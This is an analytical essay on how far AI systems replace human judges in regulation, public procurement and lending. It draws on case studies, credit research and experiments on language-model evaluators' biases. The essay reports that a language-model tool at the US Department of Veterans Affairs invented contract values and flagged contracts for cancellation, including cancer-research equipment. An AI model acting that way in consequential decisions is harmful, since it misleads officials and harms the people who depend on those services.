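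Regulated firms report far more use of AI than their supervisors do. In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026, 86% of 196 respondents used AI, up from 75% in 2024, according to Legal 500. The population and the questions had changed, so the rise is less certain than it looks. Among the 105 who answered the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. This suggests that most of these agents are at recommending or below on the ladder. The respondents don't represent the whole sector, and those most interested in AI may have been more likely to answer.

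### Government buyers and Walmart

When a government buys from a firm, it also approves it, and Albania claims to have automated that approval. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement. He said it would make public tenders completely free of corruption. Diella had started earlier that year as an assistant that helped people obtain official documents on the government's online portal.

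This would put Diella at deciding if taken at face value, but Rama described a gradual transfer of tender decisions away from the ministries, and the decree on the appointment made him responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Reuters reported at the time that the government gave no details of human oversight and did not address the risk of someone manipulating the system. The appointment is good evidence of what a government wanted to delegate, but it doesn't show that software picked the winner of a tender.

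Reducing corruption is a serious reason to automate purchasing. Where officials sell contracts, firms learn to treat bribery as normal, and a program that scored bids on price and quality could improve the norms they learn. Much would depend on who wrote the scoring rules, because a corrupt official who can no longer choose the winner may still be able to write a specification that only one bidder meets.

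The British competition regulator looks for a related fraud with its Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool, which scans data on public tenders for patterns that suggest bidders have secretly agreed who will win. According to the National Law Review, the regulator says such technology complements rather than replaces established legal and economic analysis. The tool flags patterns spread over thousands of bids, which a purchasing officer handling one tender would have little chance of spotting.

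Journalists have documented in much more detail a case at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans. In June 2025 the news organization ProPublica reported on a tool for finding VA contracts to cancel. Its author, a software engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had no experience in health care or government. The tool used a language model to label contracts “munchable” if, among other things, they did not directly support patient care.

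The model processed only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It labelled more than 2,000 of them "munchable". It also generated false values, listing around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth about $35,000. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. The VA said that its staff had vetted the contracts, and the engineer said nobody should run his code and simply follow its output.

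On the ladder, the tool counts as recommending, because officials made the cancellations. Outsiders can't easily tell how much those officials relied on it, since staff looking for savings might have cancelled some of the same contracts anyway. The criterion is more troubling. A person wrote it, but in only a few lines, so a language model had to work out from the opening pages of a contract whether, for example, maintaining a laboratory machine supports patients directly, whereas a contracting officer who didn't know could have phoned the laboratory to ask.

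*How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022), a Harvard Business Review article by Remko Van Hoek and colleagues, describes how the retailer used a chatbot from Pactum AI to bargain with suppliers. Walmart cannot negotiate individually with all of its more than 100,000 suppliers, so about a fifth had signed standard terms without negotiation. In a pilot in Canada, the chatbot approached 89 suppliers of goods that Walmart uses but does not resell, such as shopping carts. It reached agreement with 64% of them, in 11 days on average, and obtained savings of 1.5% and longer payment terms.

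Walmart's software itself decides the price and payment date, within limits that Walmart's buyers set in advance, for firms already accepted as suppliers. It has little role in admitting suppliers, which is when a buyer might ask about child labour or safety. But terms can also involve norms, such as the widely held view that a large company should pay small suppliers promptly. A chatbot whose goals include longer payment terms works against that norm. So might a human negotiator with the same goals, although a person could make an exception for a supplier who was about to miss payroll. Software agents that choose between competing suppliers would be more relevant to the argument's main concern, and so far the best evidence on them comes from experiments.

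### How far the premise holds in late 2026

The table places these systems by the most demanding work that each does, or that its owner has announced.

| System | Place on the ladder | What people still do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC risk-prediction tool | Flagging | Examine firms and make findings | In use since 2015 |
| FCA first responder | Flagging | Take the more complex cases | Planned |
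| UK bid-rigging tool | Flagging | Investigate and bring cases | In use |
| VA contract tool | Recommending | Review and cancel contracts | Used in 2025 |
| Walmart's negotiating chatbot | Deciding, within limits | Accept suppliers and set the limits | In use since a 2021 pilot |
| Diella | Deciding, by announcement | Unclear | Appointed in 2025 |

The premise that "AI judges replace human ones" is mostly false for financial regulators and public purchasing if it means that software grants or refuses approval by itself. The FCA, the SEC and the UK competition regulator all use or plan to use AI to support human decisions, and Mills advises the FCA against going as far as the observer level. Beyond Diella, there is little evidence in these fields that machines already decide which firms may operate.

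The premise is much closer to true of how regulators direct their attention. For at least a decade, they have used software to help choose whom to examine, and they now plan to use it to read firms' submissions and monitor firms that no person would have had time to watch. This changes the argument more than it defeats it. An examiner's norms affect only the firms that the examiner looks at, so the norm link comes to depend on whether the software directs people towards misconduct or towards untidy data. Where the software adds scrutiny that nobody provided before, it may strengthen the link, even if its judgments are worse than a careful inspector's.

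The situation feared in the argument is most likely to arise through approvals by tired or hurried people, which would require no law or announcement. If supervisors accepted 99 of every 100 prepared actions, the FCA could keep its promise about people in decision-making while the model's standards determined almost every outcome. A high acceptance rate could also mean that the model was usually right, so the useful test would be to add deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue and count how many the supervisors caught. Until regulators publish such results, the influence of human norms on these decisions remains unmeasured, even if a human formally makes them.

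Companies have automated more of their approvals than government agencies have, because a company needs no statute to automate a small decision and seldom has to explain a refusal. Examples include Walmart's chatbot and the credit models that approve or refuse small loans without a loan officer.

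## What happened when lending moved from officers to models

Credit is the longest trial so far of what changes when a formula takes over from a human judge. Lenders were replacing human judgment with statistical scores decades before companies could ask a language model to vet a supplier. A credit score is a number, calculated from past borrowing, that ranks people or firms by how likely they are to miss payments. Researchers can compare the scores with whether borrowers later repaid, which is much harder to do with decisions about licences or supplier lists.

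The shift from loan officers to models mostly concerns one norm, that people should pay their debts. A lender makes money by predicting repayment, so it has little financial reason to ask how a firm treats its workers unless the answer improves the prediction. Research on credit can show how an approval rule changes once officers stop applying it, but it offers little direct evidence about other norms, such as workplace safety.

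### Hard and soft information

In *Information*, Liberti and Petersen (2019) describe hard information as quantitative, easy to store and possible to pass on impersonally. Its content doesn't depend on who collected it. A bakery's bank balance, for example, is the same whichever clerk looks it up. Soft information lacks these properties. An officer who has dealt with the baker for ten years may believe she is honest, but if he scored her honesty at eight out of ten, a colleague in another city wouldn't know what his eight meant.

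In *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, a working paper that the Journal of Finance published in 2002, the economist Jeremy Stein (2000) instead defines information as soft if only the person who produced it can directly verify it. The two definitions usually agree, but they differ on a letter praising the baker's character, which anyone can store and forward but whose recipient can't check whether it is true. This difference matters for a language model because it can read such letters, but hardly matters for a credit score, which doesn't use them.

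Loan officers apply many of their norms through soft information. In Stein's example, a loan officer who believes a company president is honest, prudent and hardworking might lend on character alone, without collateral. People outside banking value these traits too. In a scoring system, they can improve a borrower's score only to the extent that they show up in the borrower's records.

### Why large banks prefer documents

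Stein asked why large banks tend to lend less to small businesses. His explanation starts with a loan officer in Little Rock, Arkansas, who finds out which local businesses are sound. He can lend on what he learns if he runs an independent bank, but if he works for a large one, head office may decide that prospects are better in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and cut Little Rock's funds. He can't talk head office out of it, because every loan officer wants more money to lend and would describe his own borrowers as excellent. Expecting this, he does less research.

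In Stein's model, a bank has two offices and four units of capital. Each office has two possible projects, each equally likely to be good or bad. In the illustrative numbers, a good project returns a net 0.10 on one unit of capital and 0.19 on two, while a bad project returns 0.05 on one.

An independent officer always has two units. If he knows nothing, he gives one to each project. Research helps him only when exactly one project is good, because he can then put both units into it and earn 0.19 instead of 0.15. Exactly one project is good half the time, so research raises his earnings by 0.02 on average.

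In the large bank, head office also does research, which can identify an office with two good projects. When only one office has two, head office sends all four units of capital there. An officer with one good project therefore loses his capital whenever the other office has two, which happens a quarter of the time. The officer's research is worth 0.02 × (1 − q/4), where q is the probability that head office's research succeeds, so it is worth only 0.015 if head office always succeeds. The large bank gains from moving money to the better office and loses from knowing less about each borrower, and either effect can be larger.

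Hard information reverses the result, because an officer who can prove that his projects are good may attract capital from the other office, and Stein assumes that officers like having more to lend. The officer's benefit from research exceeds the independent officer's 0.02 by more than z/4, where z is the probability that head office can verify what he found. If head office can always verify it, the extra benefit is more than 0.25. The officer therefore works harder than he would in a bank of his own, and he can keep quiet about anything unfavourable.

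Stein then lets officers choose between getting to know borrowers and documenting them. With the same numbers, an officer would choose documentation even if it succeeded only a tenth as often, since a tenth of 0.27 is 0.027, still more than 0.02. Much of this effort is wasted for the bank, because any capital one office wins comes from the other. Stein therefore expects layered organizations to produce many well-documented reports that aren't very informative. Meyer and Rowan explained such paperwork by shared beliefs about what a rational organization looks like. In Stein's model nobody needs to hold those beliefs, because staff write reports to win a larger budget.

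The same incentive can affect a firm's investment as well as its paperwork. *The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft*, a theoretical paper on corporate disclosure, argues that publishing more hard information, such as earnings, leads managers to cut intangible investment to raise the published figure. For example, a firm that cuts staff training reports a higher profit that year, but its accounts don't show the resulting loss of skill.

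The evidence from American banking that Stein reviews fits the model fairly well. Small banks put a much larger share of their assets into small-business loans than large banks do, and when a large bank buys a small one, the combined bank usually cuts such lending. Other local banks took over many of the loans that merged banks dropped, which suggests that the borrowers were sound. Large banks also charged small businesses about one percentage point less than small banks did and asked for collateral about 25% less often. This may be because they lent only to firms whose accounts were so strong that nobody needed to investigate further.

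The most direct evidence on the approval rule itself comes from a survey of small-business finance. Banks with over $1 billion in assets relied mainly on standard criteria from financial statements, while smaller banks departed from those criteria more often and seemed to rely more on their impression of the borrower's character. People made the decisions at both kinds of bank, so some of the loss attributed to automation in the legitimacy argument had already occurred in large organizations, where the person who met the borrower had to convince someone who hadn't.

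Technology then spread the large banks' method. The average distance between small firms and their bankers grew from 16 miles in the 1970s to 68 miles in the 1990s. The researchers who measured it took this as a sign that lenders were using more hard information. Stein expected small banks to lose some of their advantage as credit scoring and commercial data providers made more facts about small firms easy to transmit.

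### Mortgages and the missing officer

*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009; published in the Journal of Financial Economics in 2015) is the most detailed study of what happens when lenders stop collecting soft information. It examines US subprime mortgages, broadly those made to borrowers with recent credit problems, from 1997 to 2006. In those years, the share of subprime loans that lenders sold to investors, a practice called securitization, rose from about 30% to almost 85%.

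Investors could see a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, but not what an officer had learned in conversation. *Subprime mortgage crisis*, a University of Michigan article about the study, gives as examples how secure a borrower's job is and whether any large expenses are coming. Learning these things takes time, and a lender that planned to sell the loan would get nothing extra for it.

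Rajan and colleagues used a database covering more than 90% of securitized subprime loans and reported results for home purchases. According to their 2009 draft, two recorded variables, the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. Rates also converged among borrowers with the same score. The standard deviation shrank by about 0.15 percentage points a year for scores from 500 to 599, but by only about 0.05 for higher scores. One would expect this pattern if officers had previously taken the most trouble over applicants with weak scores.

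Improved accuracy doesn't seem to explain why lenders relied on scores, because predictions of default got worse even as data on subprime borrowers accumulated. Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted within two years, while the model predicted about 6%. For loans made in 2006, the average prediction was 25.5 percentage points too low. Refitting the model each year to all earlier loans reduced that error only to 15.1 points.

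The same credit score could carry a different risk once a bank stops interviewing applicants. In a hypothetical case, 100 people with a score of 600 apply for mortgages, and 20 of them would default. An officer interviews them all and turns away 15 of those 20, so the bank makes 85 loans and five default, or about 6%. A statistician who sees only the loans concludes that a score of 600 carries a 6% risk. Later the bank drops the interviews and lends to all 100 applicants, and 20% default. The applicants and the scoring method haven't changed, but the 6% estimate depended partly on the officer's screening, which the data never recorded.

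Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) conclude that lenders came to base interest rates only on the variables they reported to investors, ignoring other information relevant to the loan. They call this a case of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that statistical relationships can break down when people's incentives change.

Several checks support their account. When they used the earliest loans to predict defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before most securitization, the average error was close to zero. From 2003 onwards, the model did worse on low-documentation loans than on fully documented ones, as expected if soft information mattered most when lenders collected few documents. Falling house prices explain only part of the later failures. About half the error remained even after the researchers gave the model each state's actual house-price changes for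 the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known.

Differences between borrowers may also help explain the contrast between low and full documentation. Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida (2015) found that most of the extra risk in low-documentation loans came from borrowers who could have verified their income but chose not to, and that these borrowers were more likely to exaggerate it. So some of the hidden risk came from who applied, whatever the lenders did. An attentive officer might still have asked why a salaried employee didn't want to show a payslip. Requiring documents from everyone also has a drawback, since Ambrose and colleagues argue that the near-disappearance of these loans would restrict credit for the self-employed.

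Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, raise a more serious objection. They tested a standard statistical model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on mortgages from 2004 to 2016, including loans that lenders kept. Both models could be very inaccurate on later loans, even after 2008, when the kind of securitization that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost vanished. Kiefer and Mayock attribute this to changes in the economy that alter how a borrower's recorded traits relate to later events that trigger default. Training on a mix of good and bad years generally made the standard model more stable but did little for the random forest.

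A model's failure on later loans is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that lenders stopped collecting soft information. Rajan and colleagues base their case on where and when the errors appeared, and the near-zero errors before 2001 are harder to explain by general instability. The loss of soft information and general instability probably both contributed. Either one means that a bank can't assume an approval rule that worked on past files will keep working.

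Lenders widely treated 620 as the lowest acceptable credit score for a mortgage they hoped to sell. Benjamin Keys and colleagues compared borrowers just above and just below that score, who were nearly identical except that loans to the higher group were easier to sell. Lending jumped at 620, and low-documentation borrowers just above it defaulted more often than those just below, despite their slightly better scores. The likely reason is that loan officers examined applicants less closely once they had cleared 620. They may have done so because their lenders' own rules required closer review below that score, and not because loans above it were easier to sell.

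Subprime lenders still employed officers and brokers as they moved to models, but the investors who ended up bearing the risk could now see only the file. The closest parallel in the legitimacy argument is a regulator whose inspectors know that a program will decide on the recorded fields alone. The inspectors would have little reason to stay an extra hour at a factory if the form had no room for what they might notice.

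### Lending to small firms without an officer

Business lenders have since gone further. MYbank, a Chinese online bank affiliated with the payments company Ant Group, lends to very small firms through its "3-1-0" model, meaning three minutes to apply, one second for a decision and zero human involvement. This system is at the "deciding" level of the ladder of delegation.

Its customers include shopkeepers and online sellers, many of whom have no audited accounts and little collateral. They do have records of digital payments, which turn into data some of what an officer would have learned by visiting, such as how many customers come in and whether trade is steady. When a noodle stall wants to borrow the price of a new stove, the model often replaces no human judgment. The stall would otherwise have got no loan, because an officer's visit would have cost the bank more than the interest.

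A lending model can still respond only to conduct that shows up in its records. If two restaurants have the same sales and both pay staff in cash, the model can't detect that one of them withholds wages. If wages go through the payment app, the model could detect late payment and might well treat it as a sign of financial trouble. It would then favour the restaurant that pays its staff on time, even though no one at the bank had decided to enforce that norm. But it would do so only as long as late wages predicted default, and a profitable restaurant that underpaid its staff on a regular schedule would look like an excellent borrower.

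American bank examiners are still finding out how widely banks use such systems. Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reports that banks have extended AI from virtual assistants to more complex work, including credit underwriting. Three unnamed sources told Reuters that examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening.

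The examiners also ask about vendors and subcontractors, the protection of client data, human oversight, plans for failures and "kill switches" that would stop a system, but they aren't yet telling banks what to do. In April 2026 the OCC announced a plan to issue a formal request for information, which imposes no rules, jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It would cover how banks use AI agents and other AI tools.

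Most of these questions concern whether a bank can control its software. A bank could answer all of them well and still run a lending model that approves firms because their documents are tidy. An examiner could test for this by having experienced loan officers visit the owners of a sample of firms the model refused, then comparing the officers' verdicts with the model's. Such tests matter more if an agent also gathers the evidence. An agent that chooses which firms to ask about a fall in sales, and decides whether to accept their answers, exercises much of the discretion that Lipsky found in front-line officials, and it does so before any human overseer opens the file.

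### The officer's prejudices

Loan officers applied some norms that society rejects and the law forbids. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, a 2019 working paper by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, estimated that US lenders charged Latino and African-American borrowers 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) more on mortgages for buying a home and 3.6 more on refinancing. On a $300,000 home purchase loan, the difference costs about $237 a year. Algorithmic lenders discriminated too, but 40% less than lenders who dealt with borrowers face to face.

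The study's method addresses the usual objection that lenders charge some groups more because those groups carry more risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that guarantee many US mortgages, take on the credit risk for a price that depends on recorded features of the loan. If two loans have the same features and one borrower pays a higher rate, the lender can't justify the difference by credit risk, because it doesn't bear that risk. The comparison is imperfect because borrowers can pay more upfront for a lower rate, and some groups may do so more often than others.

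The comparison of approvals favoured the algorithms more strongly. Bartlett and colleagues estimated that discrimination led lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015, but found no discrimination in financial-technology lenders' approval decisions. Approval matters more than price for the legitimacy argument, because a firm that is refused a loan may not be offered one even at a higher rate.

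The published results on prices were less favourable to the algorithms. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) report in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* that technology lenders' rate gaps were similar to those of other lenders on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The gaps were smaller on mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency, but only for loans made in 2009–2015 and for refinancing in 2018–2019. The 40% figure is a poor summary of what automation did to prices.

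An algorithm can discriminate without an officer's prejudice if the lender uses it to charge more to people who are unlikely to compare offers, or who live where few lenders compete. The 2019 paper describes its results as consistent with both kinds of pricing. A pricing program could do this without any data on race, and more systematically than an officer could. Replacing the officer removes one source of unequal treatment, but the lender still has an interest in charging higher prices.

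These findings still weaken the premise that human judges apply society's norms. US law requires lenders to treat equally creditworthy applicants alike, and the human lenders in the study broke that norm in many of their approvals. The norm against discrimination is also unusually well suited to automation, because legislators wrote it down and a bank or regulator can test a model, but not a loan officer, on thousands of paired applications that differ only in the applicant's group.

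The same judge can enforce some norms well and others badly. In the earlier worked example, human judges approved 40 firms that respected a safety norm and 20 that didn't. Suppose that owners from an ethnic minority run half the firms in each group, and that the judges refuse a fifth of the minority-owned firms they would otherwise have approved. They now approve 36 firms that respect the norm and 18 that don't. The share that respect it is still 66.7%, so the prejudice hasn't weakened the safety norm. A document-reading program that ignores ethnicity might approve minority-owned firms at the same rate as the rest but lower that share to 56.7%. A regulator choosing between them would have to decide which failure is worse, or have the program screen for equal treatment while inspectors check safety.

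The mortgage evidence concerns households, and prejudice might have a larger or smaller effect in commercial lending. A small firm's loan often depends on the owner's personal credit and the officer's impression of the owner, so the same prejudice could easily affect it. Prejudice is less likely to affect a large manufacturer's credit line, because several bankers usually review it using audited accounts.

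### From credit scores to language models

The problem of the missing officer applies to language models. A bank that wants to replace its officers will probably test a model on old loan files, which mostly describe firms that an officer had met and accepted. The model may look accurate because the officers had already removed the worst applicants. Once the officers are gone, some firms with equally good files will be ones an officer would have turned away. A safer trial would have officers keep visiting a random sample of new applicants and check whether the model's errors grew among the rest. It would need to run through good and bad years, since Kiefer and Mayock found that machine-learning models are also vulnerable when the economy changes.

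Stein's account of discouraged officers applies less well to software. A program that assesses applications from Little Rock doesn't become less thorough when head office sends the money to Tulsa, and it needn't be designed to seek a larger lending budget. If head office runs the software, it can assess the same applications directly, so the bank relies less on reports from managers who have a stake in the decision. A language model could remove some of the layers of reporting that made large banks rely heavily on standard documents.

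Language models also accept a much wider range of evidence than a credit score does, including an officer's old notes, a customer's complaint, or an owner's explanation of why sales fell in March. They can harden soft information by Liberti and Petersen's definition, because they can turn prose into a number that a bank can store and compare. Most of it stays soft by Stein's definition, because a model can summarise a letter about the baker's honesty but cannot tell whether the letter is true. A letter from a known supplier used to be useful evidence partly because it took effort to write and put the writer's reputation at risk. Now that software can produce a persuasive one in seconds, lenders have more reason to check with the supplier directly.

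The most important difference between scoring loans and judging contractors is that loans have a measured outcome. Scoring models predict default, and a bank that lends badly eventually loses money. The default models that Rajan and colleagues tested failed visibly within two years of each loan. When a buyer asks a language model whether a contractor is "responsible", no later event settles the matter in the same way. An accident might reveal a bad contractor, but many careless firms go years without one, and nobody follows up on the good firms that the model screened out. The buyer could therefore select for well-written safety policies for years without learning that its suppliers were no safer than before.

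## What AI judges reward and how far they share human norms

Developers train a language model on text that people wrote, then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. This is the best reason to doubt the argument's fourth premise, that AI judges may not hold society's norms. The training text includes accident inquiries, court judgments and complaints about locked fire exits, so a model vetting a factory can draw on many examples of what people condemn. It may also apply those norms more evenly than an official would, since a purchasing clerk with 40 files to finish may skim the last ten, while a program can spend the same effort on each.

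Some measurements support the objection. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) cites an earlier finding that strong models such as GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time when judging chatbot conversations. Judging a conversation is very different from deciding whether a company deserves a licence, but the result suggests that a model can learn much of what people prefer without anyone writing out the criteria.

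Models also inherit biases from their training text. According to the 2025 review *AI biases as asymmetries*, the web text used in training over-represents certain languages, cultures and perspectives, so a model vetting a Vietnamese supplier might apply an American idea of a well-run firm. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions, favoured their own group and disparaged outsiders, but only some of the instruction-trained models did. This later training may therefore remove some inherited prejudice, but it also makes a model's norms depend partly on what its developer chose to reward.

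A model may also describe a norm correctly without applying it. Most chatbots will agree that withholding wages is wrong, but a firm's workers benefit only if the model gives the firm a lower score when it sees evidence of withheld wages. Experiments that make models choose or score something are therefore more informative than surveys of their stated opinions.

### Three kinds of failure

Suppose a city uses a model to vet building contractors. If contractors who injure their workers score as well as those who don't, the approval rule is missing a norm. If applications in a certain prose style score higher, it has an added bias. A model can have this bias even if it penalises injuries heavily. If the model rejects a contractor with an excellent record because a certificate lapsed while the owner was in hospital, it applies a norm without mercy.

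A researcher can find a missing norm by changing only the injury record in a file. To find an added bias, the researcher would keep the record fixed and rewrite the prose. To test for mercy, the researcher would add a circumstance that a person might consider but the rule doesn't cover, such as the owner's illness.

An added bias can be unfair while only slightly weakening the link between respecting a norm and getting approved. In the earlier worked example, human judges approved 40 firms that respected a norm and 20 that didn't, so the respecting share was 66.7%. Suppose a model makes the same decisions, except that it refuses a quarter of the firms that wrote their own applications and would otherwise have been approved. If 60% of respecting firms and 20% of the others wrote their own applications, seven firms lose approval because of how they write, but the respecting share falls only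 to 64.2%. If the model ignored the norm altogether, the share would be 50%.

Most of the available experiments concern job applicants and consumer products, and one concerns a defendant in a war-crimes appeal. None tests a model on firms seeking licences or credit, so how far each result applies to firms is a matter of judgment.

### Preference for machine-written text

The best-known evidence of an added bias comes from *AI–AI bias* by Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025). They gave language models two texts about the same item, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which item to choose. The items were 109 products from a shopping website, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Human research assistants faced the same kind of choice without knowing who had written which text.

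| Item | Model that wrote the AI text | Models choosing the AI text | People choosing the AI text | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% | −1 |

Laurito and colleagues count the models' preference for GPT-4's text as bias only to the extent that it exceeds people's. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, so some of the models' preference may reflect better writing. The product results are harder to explain this way, because people mostly preferred the advertisements written by a person, while the models overwhelmingly chose GPT-4's.

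The human figures are much less certain than the models'. Only 13 research assistants took part, six for each kind of item, and they could say they had no preference. Laurito and colleagues call the human test preliminary. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since released several newer generations, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models would behave.

Both texts described the same product, so even if the models noticed real merits in the AI text that the assistants missed, a better description was not evidence of a better product. A buyer who used such a model to compare two equally good suppliers would tend to choose the one whose brochure a model had written.

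The order of the texts complicates the measurement, since GPT-4 chose whichever film came first in 73% of cases. Laurito and colleagues presented every pair in both orders to offset this, but they point out that an order effect can still hide part of a preference. If a model picks the first text 80% of the time and chooses the AI text in nine out of ten of the remaining cases, it will choose the AI text only 58% of the time overall. The true preference may therefore be stronger than the figures in the table.

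Xu and colleagues tested for self-preference, a model's tendency to score its own text above equivalent text by others. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models came into wide use, removed the summary from each, and had several models write a new one from the rest of the résumé. A model then compared its own summary with the human one, without seeing the work history.

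After statistical controls for writing quality, the larger models had a self-preference bias of 67% to 82%. The bias is the difference between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the human one, so this range means that the larger models chose their own about 84% to 91% of the time. Smaller models had weaker biases, and the smallest had none.

The controls might have missed some real difference in quality, so Xu and colleagues also asked 18 people to compare summaries. All three models tested this way tended to choose their own summary even when the raters thought the human-written one was better. Each comparison had only three raters, but the result agrees with Laurito's.

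The pattern was much weaker when one model's summary was compared with another's. After controls, DeepSeek-V3 had a bias of 15.5% towards its own summaries over those of Meta's LLaMA 3.3 and 12% over GPT-4o's, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. None of these self-preferences was statistically significant when human raters' verdicts were used as the standard. Much of what looks like self-preference may therefore be a preference for AI prose in general. If so, a small firm that writes its bid without AI is at a greater disadvantage than one that uses a different model from the buyer's.

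To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues had models choose four candidates to interview from ten résumés, a human-written and an AI-written version for each of five people. Candidates with the AI version were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, and the difference was greatest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. The models were choosing between near-duplicates, where style can matter most, but a real employer would rarely see two résumés from the same person.

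Simple countermeasures also reduce the bias. Telling models not to consider whether a person or an AI had written the résumé reduced LLaMA's bias from 79% to 30%, but GPT-4o's only from 82% to 61%. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced GPT-4o's bias to 30%. But the two small models can outvote GPT-4o, so part of this reduction may come from letting weaker models decide. An employer would need to check that the panel still chose the better candidate when one was better.

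### When the model also sees the record

The largest of these experiments suggests that style matters much less once a model has facts to judge. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) studied only cover letters written by models. For each of ten jobs, eleven models each wrote a letter for every one of 50 candidates. Nine of those models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10, using the CV alone, the letter alone, or both. They did this four times, producing 414,000 evaluations.

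When evaluators saw only the letter, candidates scored an average of 0.45 points higher with letters by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most favoured writer, than they did across all writers. When evaluators also saw the CV, the largest average advantage for any writer was 0.12 points, and GPT-4o-mini's advantage of 0.44 became a slight disadvantage. By comparison, when evaluators saw only CVs, the stronger half of the candidates scored 2.25 points more than the weaker half.

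The evaluators also agreed closely on who the better candidates were. The rank correlation between them, which is 1 when two evaluators put everyone in the same order, was 0.91 to 0.92 whether or not they saw a letter. They agreed less on which model had written the best letter for a candidate, with a correlation of 0.63 without the CV and 0.27 with it. Models from four competing companies thus applied nearly the same standard to qualifications and disagreed mostly about style. This is some of the best support for the objection that models share a norm when they judge, in this case that a job should go to someone who can do it.

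The study by Pagan and colleagues is weaker support for the claim that the norm is a human one, because no human recruiters scored the candidates. It defined strong candidates as those whose CVs most resembled the job advertisement according to text-comparison software. Each evaluator's ranking put 86% to 94% of candidates in the same half as the software did. That could mean that both recognised suitable people, or that both responded to shared vocabulary. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because, of the letters' features, resemblance to the advertisement raised scores by far the most. A nurse who described ten years of relevant work in unusual words might do badly with all nine evaluators, and such shared errors are harder to notice than errors that only one model makes.

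Pagan and colleagues also estimated how many strong candidates would lose a place because of the model that wrote their letter. They ranked candidates by each evaluator's score for the CV alone, then gave the top 25 candidates letters from one model and the bottom 25 candidates letters from another. In the worst pairing, the top 25 used a small Llama model that runs on a laptop, and the bottom 25 used DeepSeek V3.2. With that pairing, 1.8 more of the top 25 lost their place than when all candidates used the same model.

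A figure of 1.8 in 25 would matter to the people who lost their places, but it is the worst average among many pairings. Adding letters displaced about two of the 25 even when everyone used the same writer, because many candidates had similar scores. The wrong writing model therefore roughly doubled the existing error. Some evaluators did worse, displacing up to 3.2. "Strong" is also relative here, since the evaluators gave these candidates' CVs an average of only about 4 out of 10.

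Bias varied considerably between evaluators. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased of the nine when it saw only letters and the least biased when it also saw CVs, while DeepSeek V3.2 became more biased with the CV. An organization that tested models only on cover letters could easily choose the wrong one. Measurable features of the text, such as length, readability and resemblance to the job advertisement, accounted for almost all of the writer effect, so an auditor could monitor the bias without knowing which model had written each letter.

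For firms, these results suggest the added bias will be largest where a judge relies on a firm's description of itself, such as a safety policy or a statement about sustainability. It should be smaller where the file also contains accounts, injury records or past inspection reports. The comparison may understate the benefit of records, because applicants write their own CVs, whereas labour inspectors write inspection reports. Pagan and colleagues' results give some reason to think that a language model would use such records if it had them.

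### Agents that buy

A purchasing agent has to choose among many sellers, usually with less information about each than a recruiter has about a candidate. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied how such agents choose by building a mock online shop called ACES. It displayed eight versions of a product, such as toothpaste or an office lamp, in two rows of four. The researchers randomly changed each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels, then asked a model to buy one that would suit a typical person.

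In some ways, the three models in the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, seemed to behave like sensible human shoppers. They were more likely to buy products that were cheaper, better rated and more widely reviewed, and they were about as sensitive to price as human shoppers are estimated to be. A "Sponsored" label reduced a product's chance of selection from 10% to about 8% or 9%.

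A product's position on the page also had a large effect, although it revealed nothing about the product. All three models favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns. With Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised its chance of being chosen about fivefold, from 4.5%. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and the effect persisted when they received a plain list instead of a web page. Allouah and colleagues point out that people also favour products near the top, but the researchers didn't run the same test on people, so it isn't clear how much automation adds to the effect.

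An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top row, which qualifies the claim that machines judge more consistently than tired officials. A program may judge the last file of the day by the same standard as the first, but an update could change how it judges every file. A supplier could then lose orders overnight even though neither its conduct nor anyone's norms had changed.

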